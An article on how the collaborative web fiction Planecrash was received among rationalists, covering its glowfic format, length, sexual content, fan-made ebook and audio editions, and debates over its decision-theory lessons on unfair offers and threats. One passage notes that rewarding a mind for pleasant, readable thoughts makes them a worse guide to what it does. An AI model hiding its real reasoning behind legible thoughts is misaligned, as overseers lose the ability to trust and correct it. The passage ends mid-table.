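# How Planecrash (Project Lawful) was received on LessWrong and among rationalists

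## What Planecrash is and how it was published

Planecrash, also called *Project Lawful*, is a collaborative work of fiction, about 1.8 million words long, published online as a series of forum threads. Its two main authors are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who signs his posts "Iarwain", and a pseudonymous writer called lintamande. The hero, Keltham, who comes from a much better-organised version of Earth, dies in a plane crash and wakes in a fantasy world. There, the government of a country ruled by Hell tries to learn everything he knows before he finds out who he is teaching. The name "Planecrash" is a pun, since the crash also lands him on another plane of existence. The first and longest-discussed book is "Mad Investor Chaos and the Woman of Asmodeus".

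Yudkowsky is an American artificial intelligence researcher and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He also founded LessWrong, a forum about how to reason and make decisions well. The people who gathered around it, online and in person, call themselves the rationalist community. Its founding texts are the Sequences, a long series of Yudkowsky's non-fiction essays, and a LessWrong post called *The case for turning glowfic into Sequences* credits them with doing much to build the community. Many more people know Yudkowsky for "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality" (HPMOR), a fan novel of about 660,000 words in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. Planecrash is nearly three times as long.

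### How glowfic works

The form is called glowfic. Two or more people write a story in alternating forum posts, each usually speaking for a character. It grew out of online role-playing. *Glowfic Events and Trends*, a history kept by hobbyists on Glowfic Wiki, dates the first thread to September 2012 and the word to July 2014. A member called Lambda coined it when another member was making a page for the existing stories on TV Tropes, a wiki of storytelling devices. Several early series had titles related to light, such as "Effulgence" and "Incandescence", and people already spoke of "glowy" role-play fiction.

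A glowfic thread looks a little like a chat log. Each post has a small portrait of the character who is speaking or thinking, with the character's name, a short descriptive phrase and the author's username. The portrait changes with the character's mood, and sometimes a post has no text, so the face alone shows the character's reaction. Other posts run to a page or more of thought. The other author then replies, often without knowing where the scene is going, and by custom nobody rewrites earlier posts.

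The custom has exceptions, though they seem to be small. According to TV Tropes' *Project Lawful* page, Carissa, the Chelish wizard who finds Keltham, originally spoke of "a billion dollars" in the first conversation, though neither character's world has dollars. The post now has "a billion gold".

That same conversation gives a fair idea of what the form does well. Keltham explains that the dead in his world do not go anywhere. Carissa, whose god Asmodeus rules Hell, answers that somebody should put Asmodeus in touch with Keltham's world, so that the god can collect those souls and they need not cease to exist. Keltham is delighted, because this is exactly the kind of profitable exchange he had in mind. Neither character is lying at this point, and the joke works because each author writes strictly from one character's point of view.

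### Who wrote what

Yudkowsky writes Keltham, everything about Keltham's home world, and a few minor characters. Lintamande writes Carissa Sevar, most of the other characters, and most of the country of Cheliax. Other authors, including the veteran glowfic writer Alicorn, joined later for smaller parts, and one of the later threads has five authors. There are also side stories, including one listed on Glowfic Wiki's *planecrash* page that Yudkowsky wrote with a user called Swimmer963, about a medical worker from Keltham's world at the court of the Chelish queen.

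Both main authors contributed a world to the story. Cheliax is in Golarion, the setting of the role-playing game Pathfinder, which descends from Dungeons & Dragons and has many rulebooks describing Golarion's countries, gods and spells. Lintamande had already written many glowfic threads set there. Glowfic authors share a version of Golarion, sometimes nicknamed "Glowlarion", which they have changed mostly to make it more consistent and closer to real history.

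Yudkowsky contributed dath ilan, a fictional world that Glowfic Wiki's *Selftopias* page traces to an April Fool's Day post on Tumblr. The post described a world that taught decision theory in school and had solved all its coordination problems (those where everybody would gain if all changed their behaviour together, but nobody gains by changing alone). Over time dath ilan became what glowfic writers call a medianverse, a world in which the author would be the median person. Yudkowsky's dath ilan threads made medianverses fashionable in 2021, and other writers soon created their own, some of which sent delegates to fictional summits with each other.

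The setting of dath ilan changed as it grew. In Planecrash, its people have sealed off their own history, at great expense and for reasons that almost none of them know. The posts about dath ilan that came before the glowfic don't mention this. An early thread written with Alicorn, "but hurting people is wrong", is the only one set partly in dath ilan, and some of its details are no longer true of the setting. In Planecrash, readers learn about dath ilan almost entirely from Keltham's memories and explanations.

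They see a world government, land-value taxes, prediction markets (where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts), and an order of specialists called Keepers who handle dangerous knowledge. *review planecrash*, a long LessWrong essay on the work, describes some odder institutions. The population holds a yearly exercise in overthrowing the government. One named person must be responsible for each project, company rule and regulation. Anyone whose teaching materials lower the age at which an average child learns the mathematics of cooperation receives a very large reward. In the local language, the names of persons carry a marker of agency. The world's name lacks this marker because the inhabitants have decided against becoming a hive mind, so it is written in English with a lower-case "d".

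The authors filled in the worldbuilding as scenes called for it, rather than planning it all beforehand. Yudkowsky sometimes asked on Twitter for the best way to do some practical thing so that he could write dath ilan as doing it that way.

### The story

By dath ilan's standards, Keltham is slightly cleverer than average and much more selfish. He plans to get rich by investing, marry about two dozen women and have 144 children. His society pays people to have children when it wants more of their traits, and Keltham resents that it won't pay him, as he is sure it won't. He wants to prove it wrong about the worth of selfish people by supporting a huge family with his own money.

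Carissa is a military wizard at the Worldwound, a front where the Chelish army holds back an endless stream of demons. In Golarion the dead go to one of nine afterlives according to how they lived, and most Chelish people go to Hell. Carissa expects to go there and, after long torment, be "perfected" into a devil. She prefers this to ceasing to exist, and has trouble understanding anyone who doesn't. Until now, her ambition has been to avoid being noticed by anyone important.

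She reports Keltham to her government, which recognizes his value. He knows industrial chemistry unknown in Golarion and has read many novels about starting an industrial revolution from nothing. He also knows dath ilan's mathematics of thought, which the story calls Law. Cheliax gives him a villa full of attentive students, most of them young women ordered to charm him, and calls the enterprise Project Lawful. The staff must learn as much as possible from him while hiding what Hell is, what "Evil" means in their world and what happens to people who disobey. They also hope to corrupt him so that he will stay when he learns the truth.

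Keltham begins with lectures on logic. He teaches that Law has three main parts: Validity (what follows from what), Probability (how strongly to believe something on given evidence) and Utility (how to choose consistently among outcomes). A fourth, Coordination, comes later and covers how agents can act together so that all of them get more than they would separately. He starts with Law rather than, say, steel because the physics of this new world may differ from his own. He tells the students he is more sure that Validity, Probability and Utility still hold there than that he knows why its snowflakes have six-fold symmetry.

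Keltham's lessons unintentionally undermine some of his students' loyalty to their state, which reads minds and punishes heresy. Much of what he teaches is how to notice self-deception, and these students had stayed loyal only by not looking closely at what they believed.

### How it ends

Anyone who wants to read the story unspoiled may want to skip to the next heading, because the later debate over threats can't be explained without the ending. Keltham discovers the deception at the end of the sixth thread, "what the truth can destroy", and flees to the rival country of Osirion. He learns that a large share of the people who die go to Hell to be tortured, and concludes that he would rather all of Creation ended than let this continue. Some of the gods can already destroy the world, and the existing order is a bargain among the gods, arranged so that no one with that power would prefer to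 use it. Humans suffer under its terms because they never had that power, so Keltham sets out to get it. He uses antimatter to blast his way into the fortress that guards the Starstone, an artifact that turns mortals into gods. He becomes a minor god and uses physics that no god knows to build weapons that could end everything. In the negotiations that follow, the gods agree to close Hell, to stop holding back mortal technology and to make some improvements to mortal life that take fewer resources. Keltham then puts himself into a long sleep to see whether the future will suit him better.

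The bargain depends on whether Keltham genuinely prefers destroying the world to leaving it as it is. The gods in the story refuse extortion on principle, because an agent that gives in to threats invites more of them. They would give him nothing if he were only pretending to want the world destroyed, or had talked himself into wanting it in order to frighten them. But if his preference is genuine, destroying the world is what he will do without a deal, which negotiators call his best alternative to an agreement, and the gods have a reason to offer him something better.

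In a late thread, *the meeting of their minds*, Keltham and Carissa, both with magically raised intelligence, read each other's thoughts while they look for a solution. Carissa wants a plan that would overthrow Hell without risking everything else, but finds none. Keltham's thoughts show that he has refused to dull his grief at the prospect of killing trillions of people. Dulling it would have made him more willing to kill them, and Pharasma, the goddess who made Creation and judges the dead, might have concluded that he had changed himself in order to extort her.

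Nethys, a god who can see other versions of these events, is under a similar constraint. Nethys wants Keltham to win but does not prefer destruction to the present order. If Nethys helped decisively, Keltham's demand would become Nethys's threat, and the other gods would refuse it. The same rule applied earlier, on a smaller scale, to Osirion. It could offer Cheliax a choice between a peace treaty and annihilation only because its ruler actually preferred annihilating Cheliax to the alternatives.

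### The announcement and projectlawful.com

In its first months, the story's readers were mostly people who already read glowfic. Yudkowsky announced it on LessWrong on 11 May 2022, when it was already over a million words long. The post received 112 comments and a voting score of 243. In it, Yudkowsky addresses readers of HPMOR and pretends to answer their complaints that Harry was much too cautious, that the rationality lectures were too short, and that everyone's relationships were "way way way too healthy". He then briefly describes the premise and remarks that Keltham's new friends may not have been entirely frank about what Hell is like.

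The post warns that the story is "not a story for kids, even less so than HPMOR". Besides romance and sex, it contains deliberately bad kink practices, which in the plot are meant to get people to damn themselves by hurting somebody. The post also mentions that the story contains math. The first thread has separate warnings for torture, abuse and a totalitarian state run by "the literal forces of literal Hell". Yudkowsky asked commenters not to post spoilers or use the discussion to ask the author questions about the book.

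The announcement sent people to projectlawful.com, which presents the threads in reading order. Yudkowsky recommended logging in, with a Google account or an email address, so that the site would save the reader's place. This is useful because the story is divided into threads instead of chapters, and some of them are enormous. They have titles such as "project lawful and their oblivious boyfriend" and "my fun research project has more existential risk than I anticipated". Besides the main story, there are "sandbox" threads, which are side scenes and experiments, and lectures that can be read separately. Some parts also exist in a version without the explicit sex. The LessWrong post *i compiled a ebook of project lawful for ebook readers* offered one edition with those milder versions and another with only the main story.

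The finished work is about 1.8 million words long, up from the million that Yudkowsky announced. Fans have since started dividing the first book into chapters, with a table of contents on Glowfic Wiki. The first three parts, "Places-People-Go-When-They-Are-Dead", "Customs" and "Orientation", come to about 91,000 words, the length of an ordinary novel, and take Keltham only from the crash through his lecture on Validity, Probability and Utility.

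## Length, format and sexual content, and the ebook and audio versions

Planecrash spends 91,000 words on a plane crash, some introductions and a lecture. Readers, including many who like the book, complain about its slow pace more than about anything else.

### Too many words for the plot

The most detailed complaint came from someone whose two favourite works were HPMOR and *Worth the Candle*, a web novel of 1.6 million words. They had spent 16 months reading and analysing *Worth the Candle* on a podcast, and planned to do the same for Planecrash but stopped after 200,000 words.

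In a reply to *review planecrash*, which L Rudolf L posted on LessWrong in December 2024, the podcaster thought that a serious review should have named the slow development of plot and character as the work's major flaw. The podcaster argued that in a single novel an author normally builds a world, takes at least one character through a complete arc and brings the conflict to a climax. In 200,000 words, the length of two novels, Planecrash had got through one major plot point and set up the next, about as much as usually happens in 25,000 words. The podcaster did find the mathematics and decision theory interesting in the brief stretches where they came up.

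The podcaster blamed the glowfic form. Glowfic is fun to write, and authors can produce hundreds of thousands of words with little effort, which is good for anyone who wants more of their work. But they write mainly for their own enjoyment, and perhaps for a few friends who are reading along. A stranger wants to get something from each word, such as excitement, insight or emotional release.

Another commenter, writing under Yudkowsky's LessWrong announcement, blamed the trouble on the custom of not rewriting earlier posts. The commenter said that a scene that needs a paragraph runs on for pages while an important turn gets one line, and that two players seldom manage the planning that build-up and payoff need. The commenter suggested that Yudkowsky and his co-author, lintamande, might adapt the form for an audience if they partly wanted to promote the ideas behind dath ilan. Other users downvoted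 the comment, and Yudkowsky replied that he and lintamande were both experienced authors "not in need of this advice at this level". His reply doesn't quite answer the criticism, which was about what happens to writers who can't revise, however good they are.

A user called Slider described the same rhythm more affectionately in the comments on *The case for turning glowfic into Sequences*. Slider compared glowfic to role-playing shows, where long quiet stretches lead up to sudden excitement. A weekly episode of three or four hours can be cut to a 15-minute compilation of the moments everybody remembers.

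One reader, who called Planecrash "one of the best and one of the worst books I've ever read", thought smart editing could cut it to a third of its length and lose almost nothing of value. This reader recommended it to people who deeply loved HPMOR, but told even them to skim large chunks. Another reader would have preferred a version half or a third as long, but wondered whether fans would agree on which parts to cut.

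Readers would probably disagree about what to cut. One admirer thought that some places could be shorter without loss, and that most could be for anyone who doesn't enjoy following clever characters' thoughts. In *review planecrash*, L Rudolf L admits to having skimmed, and complains of "totally plot-irrelevant tangents" about frequentist statistics and Yudkowsky's quarrels on Twitter. Yet the longest part of the review is an appreciative account, with long quotations, of how dath ilan elects its legislators, which the review says doesn't matter to the plot either and which an editor cutting for pace would have removed.

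### Vocabulary, portraits and missing chapters

Some readers gave up early. In 2022 a user called Razied, who had loved HPMOR, commented on *The case for turning glowfic into Sequences* that the first page of the first thread was already too much. Razied understood every term, but there were so many that the prose felt like "a horribly stilted form of human communication". Razied allowed that the style might suit the characters but still found it annoying. In the same discussion, Richard Kennaway described losing the motivation to continue after more or less grasping how the story's world worked, because so much was left to read.

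Nicholas Kross thought the story "really cool" but had trouble with the fantasy names. Kross considered making flashcards for the gods, and also thought of a browser extension that would replace each god's name with a description, such as "god of mad experimentation". Readers also meet terms from the rules of Pathfinder, such as spell slots (the fixed number of spells a wizard can prepare) and saving throws (a character's chance to resist a spell). In the story these are real, and the characters know about them. One admirer needed time to get used to this, because good fiction based on games usually treats such rules as metaphors.

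Much of the stilted language is Keltham's. L Rudolf L describes his "gift for interrupting any moment with polysyllabic word vomit", but finds it coherent because Keltham thinks in concepts that the local language has no short words for, and is constantly exasperated by how many syllables they take. Razied had already acknowledged that the style has a reason within the story, but that doesn't make the sentences easier to read.

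The lack of chapters bothers even people who rate the work highly. One of them gave up about four times before getting through the first book, and had to learn to judge when they had read enough for one sitting, without the chapter breaks that mark stopping points in most books. Another reader missed having clear places to "stop reading and go to bed".

Opinion on the portraits divides more evenly. Some readers see the page as clutter, and one called glowfic "borderline unreadable because of the format". Another was confused by seeing different faces for the same character. But a reader who came to the story after it was complete found nothing strange about the format, and said you just look at the picture to see whose point of view it is and read on as normal. Others say that the portraits matter more than a newcomer would expect, or that the authors chose them with care and the story would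 feel wrong without them.

### Readers who wanted it no shorter

One reader who loved nearly everything else by Yudkowsky got nowhere with Planecrash at first, and later attributed this to how the original site presented it. The next attempt, in a different layout, took about a month and a half at around three hours a day, or some 13,000 words an hour, which is an ordinary reading speed. The reader enjoyed it immensely and said "It kind of ate my life". They thought that it was probably a great work of literature and that nothing since *Game of Thrones* had been as good. They "wouldn't have wished it shorter", except for a couple of the sandbox threads, which they considered as dispensable as Tom Bombadil in *The Lord of the Rings*.

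This reader and the podcaster were judging different amounts of text. The podcaster had seen about a ninth of it, and later parts may make the slow opening worthwhile. But most people who finish 1.8 million words were enjoying them, so their satisfaction doesn't reliably predict how a newcomer will feel. Several people who finished it still thought it was too long.

One reader who abandoned Planecrash also gives reason to doubt the podcaster's diagnosis, because they objected to the story and not to the glowfic form. They went on to other glowfic, which became most of their reading for years and which they generally enjoy much more than regular books. Looking back, they said they hadn't liked the characters enough to spend so much time with them, and that Planecrash in particular wasn't dense enough.

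Some admirers also defend the length by saying that the lessons only work together with the many scenes in which characters try them out and sometimes fail. That defence holds only if the story teaches something, which is a separate dispute.

### Sex, torture and deception

Yudkowsky's announcement and the first thread both warn of sexual content, and projectlawful.com offers some parts without the explicit sex. The objections are that there is too much of it and that it excludes some readers. In *The case for turning glowfic into Sequences*, Thomas Kwa wrote that many glowfic stories have so much gratuitous sex, often with bad kink practices or torture, that they are unsuitable for children and put off some adults. Kwa started HPMOR at 14 but wouldn't recommend glowfic to most readers of that age, so if he is right, Planecrash is less suitable for young teenagers than HPMOR was.

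One reader who loved Planecrash hesitates to recommend it because not everyone likes "medium-core S&M with a side of hardcore decision theory, or vice-versa". A Goodreads reviewer called it a rare treat that the characters act sensibly given what they know and want, but felt "strongly ambivalent" about several parts of the story.

Readers who come for the sex may be disappointed. One who was obsessed with the story for months listed "the least sexy sex scenes" among its faults, and explained that they are really about moral dilemmas and deception. Another described them as mostly talking. This partly answers the complaint that the sex is gratuitous, since Cheliax is using sex to corrupt Keltham and the scenes are part of that plot. But the milder versions show that at least some of the explicit detail could be cut, and Kwa's point about 14-year-olds holds either way.

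L Rudolf L's review opens by comparing Planecrash to a mixture of a fantasy novel, a logic textbook and *Fifty Shades of Grey*. Around the turn of 2025, this drew a hostile reply from blakestacey, a moderator on awful.systems, a forum where people mock the rationalists. According to blakestacey, *Fifty Shades* is about "an abusive relationship disguised as kink", and its author didn't realise it.

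The jab is aimed at *Fifty Shades* and applies to Planecrash only by comparison. It would need some changes to work as a criticism of Planecrash, where the abuse is a deliberate part of the plot, as Yudkowsky's announcement made clear. A reader may still not want to spend weeks reading about it. blakestacey also remarked that "intelligent", as the review applies it to Yudkowsky's characters, really means "insufferable", which is a blunter version of how Razied felt about the prose.

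Some readers mind the lying more than the sex. One reader, who thought very highly of the first book, most disliked the "highly adversarial deceptive analysis" in every interaction. They understood why Keltham's situation called for it, but found it distasteful and didn't want to become good at it. Another reader listed the deception plot first among the book's strengths. New readers can probably guess in advance which reaction they will have.

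The content warnings annoyed another reader, who glanced at the top of the first thread and learned specific, shocking things about later events that the opening doesn't hint at. This reader had nothing against content warnings but wanted these behind a button. That seems sensible, since a warning specific enough to be useful will often spoil the plot for readers who don't need it.

### Text versions

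Shortening Planecrash would take an editor with a great deal of time, but programmers could make the page more readable for themselves, and several did. In 2022 a user, maia, replied to the complaint in *The case for turning glowfic into Sequences* that there was no ebook by linking to glowfic-dl, a script that downloads glowfic threads and converts them to EPUB, a standard ebook format. Another reader posted a ready-made file for people who didn't want to run a script, and planned to update it daily as the story grew. A third wrote a version with the portraits to the right of the text, so that the prose flows and readers can still glimpse who is speaking.

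The web reader glowflow was made by someone who had twice given up on Planecrash because the formatting was too hard to read. It uses glowfic-dl's code but shows the text in a browser, so readers don't have to move files between devices, and it works for any glowfic thread. Its maker read Planecrash in it for two hours the night before announcing it. It gained a dark background and controls for the width and height of the text after users asked for them.

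Glowflow was worse than the original site in other ways. Readers who reloaded the page tended to lose their place, so the maker halved the length of the sections, which helped only somewhat. One person following the new posts also found the site out of date for days, and then it stopped working until the maker repaired it.

A program called glowpub also produced ebooks, but its edition of Planecrash was broken on Mike Scher's Kindle. Scher, who was on vacation and trying to read the story on a phone in the sun, wrote a new converter that reused glowpub's saved copies of the threads. It produced 15 ebooks, with five page layouts for each of three selections of the text. Of these, the selection with only the main story, without the sandboxes and lectures, comes closest to the shorter book that critics ask for, though it removes whole side threads and leaves slow scenes in the main threads uncut.

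The choice of layout matters because some replies consist only of a character's portrait, and readers of an edition without portraits miss them. Scher recommended a plain "inline" layout for small screens and slower devices, and one with portraits for everything else. A commenter preferred a fuller layout, "avatars-moreinfo", which also keeps the short phrases under the characters' names. At first even the fullest layout left out the username on each post, so readers couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky or lintamande had written it. Scher promised to look into adding the usernames.

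The reader who finished in six weeks began with glowflow and ended up with Scher's fullest edition, then unzipped that ebook into ordinary web pages, with portraits included, and read them in a browser. This is close to the layout of the original site, so the difference in format between giving up and reading for three hours a day may have been quite small.

### Audio versions

In a 2022 comment on *The case for turning glowfic into Sequences*, Henry Prowbell wrote that Eneasz Brodski's podcast recordings had helped HPMOR reach many more people, and suggested that audio could do even more for a story whose format was putting people off. Prowbell gave no figures, but described listening to HPMOR first, realising how good it was, and then going back to reread it slowly and take notes.

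Someone made the first audio version by running the threads through Amazon's text-to-speech service and inserting the characters' names between posts, then uploaded about ten episodes of roughly ten hours each. The maker had not asked anyone's permission and offered to take the podcast down or hand it over to whoever owned the rights. The maker had neither read the story nor listened to all of the audio, and warned that some paragraphs might be garbled.

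A producer called Askwho then started over with synthetic voices from ElevenLabs, giving each character a different one. This version, also unofficial, came out weekly on the podcast host Acast and had reached eight episodes when Yudkowsky and lintamande had only the epilogue left to write. The recordings now have their own section on Askwho's Substack, Askwho Casts AI. In early 2026 the newest items on the site were essays and a Pokémon fan novel, so the weekly run of Planecrash seems to have ended by then.

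The audio version helped listeners most where the written format had confused them. The person who was put off by a character's changing face could not read the story at all, but found it easy to follow with one voice per character and had been listening for months. Others praised the sound quality. In a comment on *The case for turning glowfic into Sequences* from about 2023, Cakoluchiam called the production "quite excellent" but noted that it leaves out the portraits, including posts that consist only of a portrait.

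The audio version doesn't shorten the story and may make its length more of a problem, because some admirers advise skimming and listeners can't easily do that. One LessWrong user counted 195 episodes, about 150 hours in all, and wanted them as a single file.

Cakoluchiam also hosts a discussion podcast and book club that runs alongside the audiobook, with members of the Discord server of another podcast, *The Bayesian Conspiracy*. It was first called "It Makes Sense If You Understand Decision Theory" and is now called "We Want Headbands". The new name refers to the magic headbands that make their wearers cleverer in Golarion, and is a homage to an earlier podcast, "We've Got Worm". As the group works through the story, Cakoluchiam divides it into shorter books and chapters with descriptive titles, and the podcast's website lists them with links to the episodes. People reading the text can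 also use the list to find places to stop.

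## Its value for teaching rationality and decision theory

On 27 April 2022, two weeks before Yudkowsky announced Planecrash on LessWrong, Thomas Kwa proposed in *The case for turning glowfic into Sequences* that fans write up its lessons as ordinary essays. Kwa thought the original Sequences might account for several percent of everything the rationalist community had achieved. Yudkowsky had learned more since 2009 but had stopped writing essays, partly because of chronic fatigue and partly because he was tired of trolls and bad arguments in the comments. Glowfic was the only thing he could write without exhausting himself, so his newer ideas were going into it.

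Kwa thought most of the lessons were in a small proportion of the words, and admitted that he read fiction for enjoyment rather than knowledge. His list of possible topics included how Keltham analyses whatever he meets as an equilibrium between rational people, and why forming a hypothesis too early distorts later thinking. It also included why you should reward someone who helped you even if you weren't in contact at the time.

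He acknowledged that the evidence was thin. He listed five items and marked only one as clearly positive, which was that HPMOR had got people talking about virtues such as "heroic responsibility". Three were uncertain: nobody had extracted good essays from HPMOR, few people had written up anything they learned from glowfic, and the glowfic fans he knew disagreed about whether it contained much practical rationality. The fifth counted against the idea, because an earlier post of the kind he wanted was received less well than he expected.

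Kwa offered $300 to anyone whose attempt reached a voting score of 100 on LessWrong that year. He later commented that the bounty was still open but that he was no longer excited about it. His one reason related to teaching was that he had seen no evidence that glowfic was an important good influence on people's rationality. His other two were that Yudkowsky was now speaking in public a good deal and that AI alignment research had become better and less weird.

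Max H, a LessWrong user who admires Planecrash both as fiction and as teaching, replied that he had written two posts that drew on it to some extent. One built on a passage in the story about corrigibility, the property of an agent that doesn't resist being corrected, changed or stopped by those it serves. The other, about understanding decision theory, was only loosely inspired by the story. Neither met the terms of the bounty or got much discussion. Elsewhere Max H wished for a textbook of Law, or a "Sequences 2.0", so that people wouldn't have to pick up the ideas from glowfic.

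Kwa had said he would lower his estimate if several people tried and none of the results were good. Hardly anyone seems to have tried, so we can infer little about the lessons from the unclaimed bounty.

### What readers say they learned

One reader came away with a deeper understanding of honour, honesty and trustworthiness, which they now think of together as "Law". They thought they could explain better than before why, or whether, to follow a moral rule. But they had also read many of lintamande's other stories and couldn't separate their effects from Planecrash's, so some of the credit may belong to lintamande, although Kwa's proposal was about recovering Yudkowsky's ideas.

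Another reader said the first book had shown them how to think about a civilisation they might find themselves in, and what to ask when trying to improve it. They had only lived in one civilisation and had never really considered the question. They disagreed with many of Keltham's choices, and suspected they would set up prediction markets before building more roads, but they valued watching somebody make a serious attempt.

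In the comments on *review planecrash*, an admirer argued that the lectures matter less than what happens to the characters. The commenter said many readers get a feel for corrigibility before they reach the passage that explains it, and also come to see why rewarding a mind for having pleasant, readable thoughts makes those thoughts a worse guide to what it is doing. The commenter was thinking of AI, but Cheliax illustrates the point well because its government reads minds.

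Commenting on Kwa's proposal, Slider wrote that the explicit advice about thinking takes up little space, but that the characters usually practise it just before or after. Slider suspected that this practice was central and would be harder to shorten. Another defender thought that readers also have to care about the characters. This defender said that people spend many hours a week on fiction and none on becoming more rational, and that the Sequences had felt like work.

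These reports come from people who mostly enjoyed the story, and feeling that you understand something is weak evidence that you do. In reply to the admirer, L Rudolf L agreed that fiction communicates a worldview well but said that Yudkowsky writes worlds in which his own worldview wins. L Rudolf L described the arrangement of the gods in Planecrash as "quite fine-tuned" to make corrigibility and functional decision theory important. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, holds that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure.

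L Rudolf L thought that an author could hardly avoid this, but that success in the story is poor evidence of success elsewhere. For example, Keltham's bargain at the end works only if the gods can check that he really would prefer to destroy the world. People in real disputes can rarely verify each other's preferences in this way.

Said Achmiz went further in a comment on Kwa's proposal, saying that many of the lessons the authors apparently intended seemed wrong, and that the arguments for them often strengthened this impression. Slider doubted that the intended lessons were easy to identify, because the characters hold too many different views for the authors to share them all.

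One of the topics on Kwa's list was "Rational actors don't respond to threats", and the user Dweomite thought this might come from a scene in which Keltham is puzzled by teachers who punish students. Keltham argues that if somebody threatens to break your arm unless you hand over your shoes, you should fight, even though a broken arm is worse than losing your shoes. Dweomite at first thought Keltham was wrong, because dath ilan had worked hard to create a society where this advice was sound and Keltham hadn't noticed that he no longer lived there. After reading much further, Dweomite decided that refusing threats was a serious philosophical position and important to the plot, though Planecrash had still not explained it fully. Even a careful reader can easily mistake a main lesson for a character's error when a story teaches through characters who are often wrong.

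### Unfair offers

Some of the lessons don't depend on the story's world, because anyone can check the arithmetic. The best-known comes from a scene in which dath ilani children learn how to respond to unfair offers. Mikhail Samin's LessWrong post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* starts from this lesson.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Suppose $5 each is fair. A responder who accepts anything will get $1 from a proposer who knows this. A responder who refuses everything below $5 gives the proposer a good reason to be fair, but gets nothing from someone who honestly believes $4 is a fair offer.

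The children learn to refuse some of the time. If the offer is $4, the proposer would keep $6, so the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, which is less than an even split would bring. If the offer is $1, the proposer would keep $9, so the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9. In general, the probability of accepting an offer of *x* dollars, where *x* is less than 5, must be less than 5/(10 − *x*). A responder offered $4 receives about $3.33 on average, while the stricter rule would give nothing.

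One commenter, who hadn't read that part of Planecrash, thought of a neater rule: accept with a probability equal to the fraction offered. The proposer still does best by offering half. But a responder following this rule accepts $4 out of $10 only 40% of the time, compared with about 83% under the story's rule. In the story, responders accept as often as they can without letting proposers gain from unfair offers. The children's teachers insist that the refusals aren't retaliation. Because everybody knows the rule, nobody gains by exaggerating what they think is fair, and people who honestly disagree usually still reach a deal.

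The best policy is less clear when the proposer can make a second offer. If the responder treats each offer separately, the proposer can start very low and work upwards, never paying more than a fair share. If the responder instead accepts only a fair offer after refusing the first, the proposer can open by demanding $9, get it about half the time, and otherwise offer an even split, for an average of $7. A third policy is to refuse all the early offers, explain the rule, and randomise only when deciding whether to accept the final offer. But a person may improve an offer for an innocent reason, such as learning that the goods are worth more, and the responder often can't tell this from a bargaining tactic.

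The rule also works only if the proposer knows about it. Another sceptic pointed out that if you can announce a policy and make people believe it, you can simply commit to refusing unfair offers, without any randomness. That is true if both sides agree on what is fair, but the objection doesn't address cases where they disagree, which is when the randomness is useful.

The hardest problem is that the rule takes the fair share as given. An even split seems right when both people did equal work and value each dollar equally, but often their efforts differ, and there may be no way to compare how much each values the money. One commenter imagined a silk merchant who meets a series of highwaymen, each of whom can burn the silk if he and the merchant can't agree how to divide it. If half is always fair, the merchant has an eighth of the silk left after three robbers.

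Someone replied that the merchant should let the silk burn, whether the robber demands half of it or 1%. This follows from the same rule if the robber's fair share is zero, because the merchant must then leave him with no expected gain and so never hand over any silk. But a robber who could really protect the merchant from other robbers would be selling a service, and the two would have to work out its value.

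### Threats and deterrents

Samin's post extends the rule to threats in general. One example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, each gets −100. If one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver an average of 2, which Samin takes as the fair result.

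Now suppose the other driver has committed to going straight. Samin's rule is to swerve 97% of the time. The other driver then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the coin toss would have given them. You average about −4, which is far better than certain death at −100 but worse than the −1 from always swerving. You give up those 3 or so points to make the commitment a bad idea for the other driver. So "Rational actors don't respond to threats" is too simple even for someone who largely accepts the story's theory.

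To apply the rule, you need to know what counts as a threat. One commenter on Samin's post suggested that an apparent threat is only a promise if carrying it out leaves the party making it no worse off than never having made it. A bank that says it will repossess your house unless you pay the mortgage is acting in its own interest, and you would be foolish to ignore it.

This is a useful test, but it classes many ordinary deterrents as threats. Samin had no objection to using prison to protect the public from a person who would commit more crimes, but he thought that punishment meant only to discourage people wouldn't work on smarter people. A commenter replied that the state still has a reason to follow through, to influence everyone else. Samin answered that a population of smart people would overthrow a government that did something unfair, which again makes the matter depend on what is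 fair.

L Rudolf L's review had noted the same tension between refusing threats and making commitments to deter them. One reader asked whether the difference was moral, but rejected the idea because decision theory is supposed to work for agents with any goals. The reader joked that "to make threats" might be an irregular verb, called deterrence when I do it, escalation when you do it and blackmail when they do it. Another commenter saw no problem, since in both cases an agent is only preventing the other party from getting more than is fair. But two agents who disagree about what is fair can each say this of themselves and accuse the other of making threats.

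A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies this problem in connection with AI, raised a more basic doubt. The target of a threat wants to be known for refusing no matter what the threatener does, but the threatener has the same reason to become known for carrying out threats no matter what the target does. Cooperation among targets might break this symmetry, but the commenter thought threateners may have advantages too and was not convinced that clever agents would avoid the problem. Another participant recalled Yudkowsky saying, at a party about a year earlier, that nobody yet had a formal version of the theory that could be used to derive results like Samin's. The arithmetic of the children's rule is correct, but it doesn't show that capable agents will stop threatening each other.

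Some readers found a more modest use for the lesson. One had never understood why dath ilan would let aliens destroy the universe rather than pay them five dollars, since people give in to much worse threats all the time. On a second reading, they decided that institutions could adopt a policy of refusing threats even where individuals couldn't. For instance, companies might do better if they all refused to pay ransomware attackers, though at first refusing would cost more than paying.

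### Dividing the gains when effort differs

The children in Planecrash discover for themselves that fairness is difficult. In their next game, two of them have to work together on a puzzle to win 12 jellychips, and sometimes one has to work much harder than the other. Somebody suggests that each child rate their own effort from 0 to 12 and that they split the chips as close to the ratio of those ratings as possible.

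In the discussion of L Rudolf L's review, one commenter tested this with numbers. Suppose Aylick's effort is worth three chips to her and Brogue's is worth one to him. The children's method divides the 12-chip prize three to one, so Aylick gets 9 chips and Brogue gets 3. But their combined effort was worth 4 chips, so they gained only 8 by working together.

The commenter split this gain using the Shapley value, which gives each participant their average marginal contribution across all possible orders of joining. Neither child can solve the puzzle alone, so the first to join adds nothing and the second adds all 8, for an average of 4 each. With their efforts added back, Aylick gets 7 chips and Brogue gets 5.

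| Division of 12 chips | Aylick's chips | Brogue's chips | Aylick's gain after effort | Brogue's gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
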